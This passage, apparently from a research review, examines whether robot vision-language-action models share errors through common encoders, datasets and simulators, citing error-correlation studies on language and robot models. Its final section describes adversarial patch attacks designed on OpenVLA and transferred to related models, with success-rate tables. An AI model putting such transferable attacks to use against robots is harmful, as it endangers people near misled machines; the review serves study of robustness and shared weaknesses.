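Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, measured how well web-trained encoders work for robots. They attached the same simple action head to nine backbones and trained each on the same robot data. Freezing the encoder, so that training could not change it, cut the simulated robot's success rate on one set of tasks from 55.25% to 13.25% with PaliGemma as the backbone, and from 48% to about 24% with the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model they tested. Freezing the word embeddings made little difference.

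To test whether the simulated pictures were simply unfamiliar to an encoder trained on photographs, Zhang and colleagues first trained a Qwen3-VL model to predict robot actions from real camera images. They then froze its encoder and trained the model as a robot policy. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7% if the first stage had changed the encoder, but only to 28.0% if it had changed the language part alone. Features that are good enough to answer questions about pictures evidently lack some of what a robot needs to control its movements.

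Suppliers therefore have good reason to retrain the encoder, which moves it away from the version other suppliers started with. But the evidence for retraining is mixed. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on a Qwen2.5-VL robot model and found that freezing the encoder cut success by 40%. *MAPS* (2025) found that freezing it generally improved performance in OpenVLA and related models. The results may differ because DINOv2 already supplies the geometric detail that PaliGemma and Qwen have to learn from robot data.

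*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on robot actions degrades a model's pretrained visual representations. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) proposes keeping two copies of the encoder, one frozen and one trainable, and giving the policy features from both. Two robots that used this design with the same pretrained encoder would share the frozen copy's features, but the trainable copy's features could differ.

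Whether robots share an encoder's faults also depends on who retrained it. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) notes that SmolVLA's encoder stays frozen. VLA-Dreamer's developers thought such an encoder might miss the precise location of objects, so they chose a model whose supplier had already updated the encoder, then froze that encoder while adapting the model to their own robot. A supplier's retraining can make its customers' encoders differ from those used by other suppliers' customers, but customers who freeze the updated encoder still share its faults, like the two makers in the glass-door example.

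Retrained models can still fail at the same task. In one task, Zhang and colleagues gave each model 24 trials to stack a cube. Robot policies built on six Qwen models, from two generations and with 2 to 31 billion weights, failed every trial even though training had changed all their encoders. So did the policy built on PaliGemma 2. The policy built on Kosmos-2, an older and smaller Microsoft model, succeeded seven times.

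This result does not look like a weakness of one model family, because PaliGemma 2 shared it. All the policies had the same action head, the same robot data and one low-resolution camera view, any of which could have caused the failures. The action head seems to matter. π0, which has the original PaliGemma as its backbone but a more elaborate action head, stacked the cube six times, while the original PaliGemma with the simple head stacked it once.

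In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a study of attacks that transfer between models, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared more directly what two robot models extract from an image. They gave both models the same images and tried to predict one model's visual features from the other's with a single linear formula, which accounted for about 65% of the variation. This similarity is substantial, but two encoders that both represent a scene correctly would also resemble each other. Linking the similarity to shared errors would require comparing the features on scenes where the robots fail.

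### What other sensors can add

The image encoder is rarely a robot's only source of information. GR00T N1.7 also receives joint positions, joint speeds and the position of the hand, and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 also receives joint readings. If one of these inputs differs between two scenes, the policy can tell the scenes apart even when the encoder gives the same output for both.

An extra camera is a limited remedy because the model normally runs the same encoder on every view. A wrist camera may show a mug handle that the head camera can't see, but it won't help much with a label that the encoder misreads from any angle. Cameras can still reduce the overlap in errors between brands if makers mount them in different places, because the encoder then gets different pictures of the same object.

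Depth sensors measure distance without relying on anything the encoder learned from captions. The published input lists for GR00T N1.7 and On-Device 2 include colour images but no depth data, so a maker would have to add it through other software. Depth data doesn't always help, because a laser beam may pass through that glass door and the sensor could also register an open doorway. An ultrasonic sensor would detect the door because sound reflects from glass.

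Such a sensor prevents an accident only if it can stop or change the robot's movement. Google DeepMind's model card recommends separate controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, along with hardware-specific safety mechanisms. If those controllers use independent sensors, two robots could misread the same scene, but only one might cause harm.

Joint sensors measure the robot's own body, so they mostly reveal a mistake after the robot has begun to act. For example, a gripper that closes completely has missed the mug. Joint readings may also improve performance more generally. ThinkAct, a robot model built on Qwen2.5-VL, uses them and succeeded in 70.9% of trials on a set of long tasks. Zhang and colleagues built a simpler policy on the same backbone without joint readings, and it succeeded in 45.0%. They suggest that the readings may explain the difference, although ThinkAct's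 developers also trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

When robots depend on closely related vision encoders, the errors most likely to go uncorrected concern details that only a camera can capture, such as the wording of a warning label or the number of bottles left in a crate. Measurements of distance and joint position don't reveal these details, so the robots have no other way to correct a misreading.

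## Do shared training data, simulators and synthetic data create shared blind spots?

Two robot models with unrelated backbones may still have learned from the same recordings. Robot demonstrations are slow to record, so developers reuse each other's. If a dataset leaves out some kind of scene, or always shows it in the same way, every model that learns from it may have the same blind spot and fail on that kind of scene.

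### The common datasets

Much of the open data comes from four collections. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, including the *BridgeData V2* recordings (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023), which were made with equipment costing about $4,000. For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 13 institutions used identical robots on wheeled desks and moved them to a new scene after about 20 minutes of recording. AgiBot World comes from a 4,000-square-metre facility laid out to represent five types of workplace and home (*AgiBot World Colosseo*, 2025).

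| Dataset | Recorded trajectories | Robots | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | More than 1 million | 22 kinds, of which four dominate | About 300 scenes |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,096 | One low-cost arm, the WidowX 250 | 24 settings, with most data from seven toy kitchens |
| DROID | 76,000 successful ones | One arm, the Franka Panda | 564 scenes in 52 buildings |
| AgiBot World | More than 1 million | Over 100 identical humanoids on wheels | 106 scenes |

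Open X-Embodiment is less varied than its 22 kinds of robot suggest. Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) calculated in *OXE-AugE* that four of these robots (Franka, xArm, Kuka iiwa and Google's robot) supply over 85% of its real trajectories, each of which records one attempt at one task. Most of the skills are picking things up and putting them down, usually on a table top.

Octo, OpenVLA, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 all learned from Open X-Embodiment. The newer RLDX-1 also uses it, along with DROID and AgiBot World, according to the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026). *Zeva-Ego* (2026) combines AgiBot World with 7,434 hours of simulated demonstrations from another open dataset. But some leading suppliers have moved away from Open X-Embodiment. π0.5 and the original Gemini Robotics largely avoid it, as Xing, Luo and colleagues note in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025).

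### How a model learns the wrong cue

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that happens to predict the right action in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose one laboratory always films from the left and records a robot putting a can in a box, while another always films from the right and records a robot putting a sponge in a bowl. A model is trained to reproduce the recorded movement, and the camera angle predicts that movement as well as the instruction does, so the model can learn to use the angle instead. Separate models trained on these recordings can learn the same shortcut, so if a user films from the left and asks for the sponge, they may all reach for the can.

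Xing and colleagues produced this error on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each with a different object and camera angle. When they paired the instruction from one set with the camera angle from the other, the model succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the task it had learned from that angle instead. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, the model stopped using the camera angle to choose the task, and its success rate rose to 75%.

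Their mathematics explains why the extra object helped. Let u stand for what should determine the movement, such as the instruction, and v for what should not, such as the camera angle. The strength of the false link between them is the normalised mutual information, which is 0 when v reveals nothing about u and 1 when each fully determines the other. For two equally large sets that have no values of u or v in common, and within which u and v vary independently, it is

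Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4).

C measures the variety inside the two sets by adding up the entropies of u and v in both. A single fixed value has an entropy of 0 bits, and four equally common values have 2 bits. With one angle and one instruction per laboratory, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four of each, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. Variety inside each laboratory therefore weakens the shortcut but can't eliminate it unless the two sets also have something in common, which the third object gave them.

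Xing and colleagues also found that three different models trained on Open X-Embodiment made the same mistake. In a simulation that imitates scenes from the dataset, the models were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task appears only in the BridgeData V2 part of the dataset and the can task only in a part that Google recorded, so the models had probably linked the look of the scene to Google's tasks. The test did not measure how often such errors occur or include models trained on other data for comparison. Xing and colleagues also did not identify which cues such models pick up from the full dataset.

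### Familiar tasks in altered scenes

LIBERO is a popular simulated test with 130 tasks for a Franka arm and 50 demonstrations of each, according to *MemoryVLA* (2025). Developers usually fine-tune a model on those demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models, four of them versions of OpenVLA, under seven kinds of change: to the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures or the image noise. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the models under four of these changes.

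| Model | Original scenes | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 |

All ten models lost at least 44.9 percentage points when the arm started in a different pose. The camera results varied more, partly because of hardware. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera, and a version without it fell to 16.8%. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees but less so for doubling its distance from the scene, as some tests did.

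Such a blind spot can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose half of all scenes are original and half have a moved camera, and Nora and UniVLA fail independently within each half at the rates in the table. The correlation coefficient ρ across all scenes is then about 0.77, because both models mostly succeed in the original scenes and almost always fail in those with a moved camera.

Scores have risen since 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the altered scenes for a model that had also learned from the standard LIBERO demonstrations. It scored 96.2% with changed starting poses, so models that learn from common data can avoid some weaknesses. But it scored only 60.9% with a moved camera. Another recent model, tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), scored 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with a changed starting pose. A third, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in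 Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), handled image noise better than any other model in the paper's comparison but fell to 9.8% with a moved camera.

### Repeating a familiar demonstration

Changes to the wording of instructions did relatively little damage in Fei and colleagues' tests, apparently because the instructions had little influence on what the robot did. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on one group of tasks when they deleted the instruction. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the demonstrations had shown alphabet soup being picked up, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the soup.

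Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied this failure in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which belong to different model lineages. They used versions fine-tuned on LIBERO and changed the instruction or the scene, mostly so that success required a new movement. In 69% of 381 trials, π0.5 repeated a familiar behaviour: the scene's original task, another task from the demonstrations, or a mixture. It at least roughly followed the changed request in 27% and broke down completely in 4%. GR00T N1.7 repeated a familiar behaviour in 73% of the same trials and followed the request in 14%.

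These failures can look competent to an operator, because the arm may move smoothly and accurately towards the wrong object. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them by 10 centimetres. Each time, π0.5 accurately tracked the object now in the target's old place rather than the one named in the instruction.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the demonstrations, in which each instruction goes with a narrow set of movements. A model that picks a movement from the instruction alone fits such data as well as one that works out where the object is. More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem, since success with swapped objects or new targets stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks whether they used a quarter of the demonstrations or all of them. Demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements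 in different scenes helped much more. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each model, a training method built around pairs of such demonstrations raised success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

The similar percentages for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 don't show whether the two models failed in the same trials. Both models also learn from demonstrations using the same mathematical method, so the method as well as the data could contribute to the pattern.

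### Errors from a simulator

Companies that share no weights or recordings may still train in the same simulator, and every simulator simplifies the world. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) divides the resulting differences from reality into a perception gap, in what the sensors register, and an action-dynamics gap, in what happens when the robot moves and touches things. Suppose two companies separately train policies in a simulator that gives wet and dry glass the same friction, and both policies learn a grip just firm enough for dry glass. Both robots will then drop wet glasses. If the simulator also leaves out glare from polished floors, neither policy will have been trained to handle it.

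In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies to make a simulated humanoid copy 14 recorded movements, to measure how much a policy depends on its simulator. An attempt failed if the body's average distance from the recording was more than half a metre. Policies trained in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim succeeded 95.7% of the time there but only 3.6% of the time in MuJoCo, another widely used simulator. Policies trained in Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator, succeeded 50% of the time in MuJoCo. Training in Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and a third simulator, Genesis, at the same time raised the success rate in MuJoCo to 56.4%.

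Engineers usually try to close the gap by domain randomization, varying friction, lighting and other settings during training. This exposes the policy to more conditions but doesn't change how the simulator calculates contact, so any error in that method remains. Training in several simulators addresses such errors more directly. However, *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes "simulator lock-in", in which a team settles on one simulator because supporting another would take too much engineering work. Lock-in makes the long list of users of NVIDIA's Isaac simulator more significant. Figure and 1X train their own models, but if both rely on Isaac, their robots could share its errors in calculating contact.

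Lei and colleagues compared success rates across simulators. Their results make it plausible that sharing a simulator correlates errors, but they did not measure how strongly. They could have done so by training two independent policies in one simulator and checking whether both failed on the same movements.

Synthetic video could spread errors in a similar way. If NVIDIA's Cosmos tended to show dropped cups landing upright, every policy trained on its output would learn the same error. Real recordings in the training data might correct it if they included dropped cups.

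### How shared tests hide shared errors

Some tests resemble the training data too closely to reveal a shared blind spot that developers could otherwise correct. *MemoryVLA* trained its model on BridgeData V2 for a simulated test that imitates BridgeData scenes, and on Google's recordings for a test that imitates Google's scenes. NVIDIA reports gains on both tests for GR00T 1.7. The standard LIBERO test keeps the camera where it was in the demonstrations, so competing developers' models can all pass even if they depend on that camera position.

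When developers compete on the same test, their models' remaining errors can also become more alike. Developers fix the failures that lower their scores and have less reason to look for others. Once several models score above 95%, a larger share of their remaining errors will probably be kinds the test can't detect.

LIBERO-Plus exposes some of these errors, but its designers chose the changes in advance. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* that such tests don't target a particular model's weak points. Their program varies 25 settings, including object positions, camera pose, light and colour, to find a diverse set of scenes in which a given model often fails. Running one maker's model on scenes where another's failed would directly test for shared blind spots.

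### Can more varied data remove more errors than it shares?

There is good evidence that pooled and varied data makes robots more reliable. O'Neill and colleagues found that a number of robots performed better when the model was trained on data from several kinds of robot than when it was trained only on each robot's own data. Khazatsky and colleagues tested six tasks in four locations, including offices and homes, and found that adding the DROID dataset improved performance by an average of 20% over earlier datasets. Ji and colleagues edited existing recordings to show nine different arms, which raised success by 24 to 45% on combinations of arm and gripper that were not in the training data. Simulation can also help despite its errors. *Point Bridge* (2026) cites several projects in which a mixture of simulated and real data worked better than real data alone.

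Newer datasets also include more of what earlier ones left out. In September, AGIBOT (2026) released 11,430 trajectories that include 1,369 failed attempts as well as human corrections. NVIDIA trained GR00T 1.7 on about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and first-person video of people, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation. Human video can show far more homes and objects than a robot laboratory can, but it doesn't include a robot gripper's touch readings or movements. NVIDIA reports a 61% gain over the previous version on one test based on DROID, but it changed the backbone at the same time, so the video may account for only part of the gain.

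Adding variety to training data mainly helps with the conditions that the added data covers. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was changed. Badly organised variety can even make a model worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. One model's success rate on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero because each angle had become a cue for a task.

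A larger common dataset reduces shared failures only if it lowers the robots' failure rate by a larger factor than it raises the fraction of failures that coincide. Suppose two makers' robots each fail on 1% of scenes and a tenth of those failures coincide, so both fail on 0.1% of scenes. Both makers then adopt the same larger dataset, and half of their robots' failures coincide. Shared failures become rarer only if each robot's failure rate drops below 0.2%. If it drops to 0.1%, both robots fail on 0.05% of scenes, half as many as before, even though their errors are more strongly correlated.

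## How often do related models actually err on the same cases?

Shared components and training data can cause robots to make the same mistakes, but the only way to find out how often this happens is to count the errors they have in common. The best counts are for language models, because researchers can cheaply ask hundreds of models the same thousands of questions and record every answer.

### Wrong answers that language models have in common

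In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two public collections of multiple-choice answers. One came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other came from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

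Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would give the same answer a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

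On Hugging Face, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement between models, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, and accuracy mattered far more. Other things being equal, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than two models of average accuracy. In a third test, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, more accurate models also made more similar errors, but a shared developer had no clear effect.

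This measure differs from the coefficient ρ, which depends on how often both models fail. Two models could seldom fail together and still always pick the same wrong answer when they do. A measure called error consistency is closer to ρ. It starts from the fraction of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, c(observed), and subtracts the fraction expected from their accuracies alone, c(expected):

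k = [c(observed) − c(expected)] / [1 − c(expected)].

For the two robots that each fail on 1% of scenes and share half of their failures, k and ρ are both 0.49. The two measures are equal whenever both models fail equally often.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for a model's confidence in each option. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

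Sharing a supplier may raise the correlation between two models' errors less than one would expect. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 language models from nine providers. On a mix of tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for two models from the same provider and 0.46 for two from different providers. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. If robot models followed this pattern, ρ(same) would be only slightly higher than ρ(different), and supplier concentration would matter little.

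The highest figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all since superseded) for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

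However, part of the 0.77 comes from the way error is calculated, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose half of the questions resolve as "yes", and two forecasters who know nothing about the subject guess probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both guesses tend to be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.86. A high correlation can therefore arise without any shared fault, although this example doesn't describe the three models, which did have some skill.

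### Hard cases and the choice of baseline

Any claim that two models agree too often needs a baseline, which is how often models with nothing in common would agree. The formulas for ρ and k calculate this baseline from the models' accuracies and assume that every case is equally hard.

A small example shows what this leaves out. Three robots, A, B and C, each face the same 1,000 scenes, of which 200 have strong glare. Each robot fails on 5% of the clear scenes and 50% of the glare scenes. A and B have unrelated models and fail independently within each kind of scene. A and C have related models.

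| Scenes | Failures of each robot | A and B both fail | A and C both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear | 40 | 2 | 21 |
| 200 with glare | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| All 1,000 | 140 | 52 | 96 |

Each robot fails on 14% of all scenes, so the usual baseline for two robots is 0.14 × 0.14 × 1,000, or about 20 shared failures. A and B share 52, which gives a correlation of 0.27. But they share only 2 failures in the clear scenes, as expected from independent robots that each fail 5% of the time, and 50 in the glare scenes, again as expected. Scene difficulty therefore accounts for all of the correlation between A and B. The correlation between A and C falls from 0.63 across all scenes to 0.5 within each kind of scene, so their related models do add shared failures.

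Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this correction to the language-model results. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for wrong options that almost every model tends to pick. If two models each independently pick the same one of these options in 70% of their errors and split the rest evenly between two others, they agree on 53.5% of their shared errors, not far below the 60% on Helm.

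Jo and colleagues fitted the formula and then correlated the residuals. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This correction can also hide a real shared fault, because an analyst usually has to infer difficulty from the models' own failures. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors looked uncorrelated because the formula classed any question they all got wrong as hard. Correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other developers, some of which got those questions right. Similarly, if every robot in a test has the backbone that confuses glass with an open doorway, the glass door looks like a hard scene, and only testing a robot with a different backbone would show that it isn't.

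Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so it's impossible to tell from the data alone which baseline is right. They recommend choosing several baselines on principled grounds before the analysis, comparing the results and investigating any differences. On HELM, they couldn't determine whether the models shared faults beyond what question difficulty would explain. On Hugging Face, they concluded that some did, because the models fell into groups that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at.

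Goel and colleagues had judged that difficulty didn't explain their result, since the models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Both they and Jo and colleagues could be right, because Goel's team checked whether difficulty explained the rise in similarity with accuracy, whereas Jo's team questioned the overall level of similarity.

For robots, the right baseline depends on the decision. An insurer covering thousands of robots cares about the total correlation, because glare that stops every brand is as costly as a shared software fault. A warehouse choosing a second supplier needs to know how much correlation remains after accounting for how hard the cases are, because only that part would fall if it bought a different model.

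### Failing in the same way

Robot trials are slow and expensive, so there is much less evidence from robots. Two recent studies compared how policies fail. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) fine-tuned four policies for the SO-101, a cheap desktop arm, with 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks. They ran each policy 20 times on each task. Three were VLA models, and the fourth, ACT, learns only from demonstrations and has no vision-language backbone. The table gives percentages, and a failed trial can count in both of the middle columns.

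| Policy | Trials that succeeded | Failed trials with an unstable grasp | Failed trials with a state mismatch | Recovery after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.8 | 94 | 98 | 6 |
| SmolVLA | 32.5 | 93 | 70 | 3 |
| Wall-X | 51.3 | 100 | 62 | 21 |
| π0.5 | 56.3 | 91 | 46 | 31 |

In a state mismatch, the policy carries on as though an earlier step had worked, for instance by moving to the box with an empty gripper. The policies differed widely in how often this happened and how often they recovered, but nearly all failed trials involved an unstable grasp. A shared backbone can't fully explain the bad grasps, because ACT had them too. The imprecise arm and the demonstrations, shared by all four policies, are more likely causes.

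In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran three policies 500 times each in the LIBERO simulator and found a characteristic failure for each. π0 often repeated an unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST swung the arm about, and OpenVLA tended to stop moving. Closely related models can evidently fail in different ways, since π0 and π0-FAST belong to the same model family, although π0 produces movements by refining noise and π0-FAST outputs them as tokens. *FailureSpot* describes these failures as tendencies and doesn't count how often each policy failed in each way.

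Neither study shows whether the policies failed on the same trials, which is what correlation measures. Suppose one robot loses its grip only on wet cups and another only on heavy ones. They fail in the same way, but they both drop the same cup only if it is both wet and heavy.

Success rates alone can't show whether two policies fail on the same trials. In Yu and Qiu's tests, which did not match trials across policies, π0.5 and Wall-X each moved a pen across the table in 95% of trials and almost never sorted coloured blocks. Even if the two policies failed independently within each task, their failures would have a correlation of about 0.44 across the four tasks, simply because some tasks were harder than others.

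### Ten models on the same tasks

The closest published work to a trial-by-trial comparison is a study of planning. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten general-purpose vision-language models the same 157 tasks, mostly in simulation, with one attempt per task. The tasks included household chores, navigation and science experiments. All ten models failed the same 15 tasks, and all ten succeeded on another eight. If the models had failed independently at their published rates, the expected numbers would be 0.14 and 0.02. Large differences in difficulty between the tasks could produce both excesses.

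Huang and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the correlation for one pair of models. OpenAI's Astra failed on 31 tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 47, and both failed on 20. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about 9. The correlation is 0.37. Fifteen of the 20 shared failures were on tasks that every model failed, and without those tasks the correlation drops to 0.07.

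That second figure is probably too low, because discarding tasks that both models failed reduces the correlation. It also rests on the assumption that all 15 tasks were merely hard. Eight of them required a simulated body to sit down, which none of the ten models ever did. The results don't show whether this reflects a demanding test or a weakness common to all current models. The models tested plan actions rather than control movement, so the figures are most relevant to robots that get their plans from a general-purpose model.

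Data for a similar calculation with movement models already exist. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran six robot policies on the same 400 simulated set-ups, changing the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, arm response and wording separately and then all together. They repeated this at three levels of severity and released the result of every run. Their analysis compares conditions within each policy. For example, at one level OpenVLA-OFT passed about as many set-ups with all six changes together as it passed under all six separately, but the two results differed on more than a quarter of the set-ups. The released results could also be used to compare policies, such as π0.5 and SmolVLA, which both have SigLIP encoders. However, all six policies controlled the same simulated arm, so the comparison would not show whether robots of different brands err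 on the same cases.

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 4,284 runs of seven policies on real robots at seven universities. An evaluator arranged a scene, ran policies one after another from closely matched starting positions, and scored them without knowing which was which. The team used the scores to rank the policies. All seven policies derived from PaliGemma or π0 and ran on the same type of arm, so the data include no unrelated model and no second brand of arm.

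Indirect evidence also suggests that policies don't always get stuck at the same point. *SWAP* (2026) describes a program that chooses between policies at each step of a task. It succeeded in 96.7% of trials, against 63.3% for the best single policy. A gap that large would hardly be possible if the policies all went wrong at the same moments.

No published study appears to have tested robots of different brands on the same physical scenes and compared how often two robots fail together when they share a model and when they don't.

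### The missing experiment

Such a study needs at least two robot bodies, A and B, from different makers, and two models, X and Y, from different lineages. Engineers would fine-tune each model for each body, as a robot maker would, to give four robots: AX, AY, BX and BY. Every robot would then attempt the same scenes, with a definition of failure fixed in advance. The effect of sharing a model is

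D = [ρ(AX, BX) + ρ(AY, BY)] / 2 − [ρ(AX, BY) + ρ(AY, BX)] / 2.

The first half is the average correlation for pairs that share a model, and the second half is the average for pairs with different models. Every pair combines body A with body B, so hard scenes raise both halves by roughly the same amount, and their effect largely cancels out in D. If D is close to zero, sharing a model adds little correlation beyond what scene difficulty already causes. The two halves also estimate ρ(same) and ρ(different), which an analyst needs to calculate an average correlation from supplier concentration.

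The cancellation is imperfect if one model fails much more often than the other, because ρ for a mixed pair then cannot reach 1. A second analysis should therefore estimate each scene's difficulty directly, using a formula like the one Jo and colleagues used. That requires more than two lineages, including at least one with a different backbone and different training data. Otherwise the analysis would again count a blind spot shared by X and Y as difficulty.

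Each robot should also attempt every scene several times, because many policies start from random noise that can change the outcome. The correlation between a robot's own repeated runs is the highest one could reasonably expect between two different robots. If AX's runs have a correlation of only 0.6 with each other, a correlation of 0.5 between AX and BX is almost as high as it could be. Single runs can also make models look more complementary than they are. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found that chance could account for much of the apparent benefit of combining lightly retrained models.

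The results should include the number of scenes on which every robot fails, because pairwise correlations don't determine it. In Chen's largest test, all 67 language models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The true rate is uncertain with only 17 such problems, but the prediction was probably too low.

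The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If each robot fails on 1% of scenes, 4,000 scenes would yield only 40 failures per robot. Two robots would share 20 of these if half coincided, and about 0.4 if their failures were independent. Testing four robots three times on each scene would take 48,000 runs, eleven times as many as Atreya and colleagues carried out for RoboArena. A study with harder scenes would need fewer runs. If each robot failed on a fifth of them, 400 scenes would yield 80 failures per robot, with 40 shared if half coincided and 16 if they were independent. That would take 4,800 runs, slightly more than RoboArena. The researchers would have to select the hard scenes with a robot outside the comparison, because scenes chosen for AX's failures would also produce more failures in robots that share its weaknesses.

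## Does an attack made for one robot model work on others?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that misleads a vision model when it is in the camera's view. An attacker can design the pattern using one model and then show it, unchanged, to another. If the patch makes the second model fail too, the attack has transferred.

Researchers can test whether two models share a weakness by checking whether an attack made for one also works on the other. Showing both models the same patch in every run is faster than waiting for two good models to fail in ordinary scenes. But attackers search for the most damaging pattern they can find, and robots would almost never meet such a pattern by accident. An attack that transfers can therefore reveal a shared weakness, but not how often that weakness causes errors in normal work.

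Any patch can lower a robot's success rate just by hiding part of the scene. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a plain grey patch covering 5% of the image cut OpenVLA's success rate in the LIBERO simulator from 68.75% to 48.15%. A fair test therefore compares the attack with a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place.

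### From OpenVLA to its relatives

In November 2025, Lu and colleagues published UPA-RFAS, a method for making patches that transfer between models. They made two patches on OpenVLA, one from simulated images and the other from real camera images in BridgeData V2. Each patch covered about 5% of the image. They tested the patches on other models in LIBERO, with 400 runs per result. The table gives success rates in per cent.

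| Model tested | Relation to OpenVLA | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | Fine-tuned from it | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four models for separate groups of tasks | Fine-tuned from it | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | Different backbone and action head | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

Both patches did far more damage to models derived from OpenVLA than to π0. But a model's origin can't explain why the damage differed between the two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT, because both were derived directly from OpenVLA.

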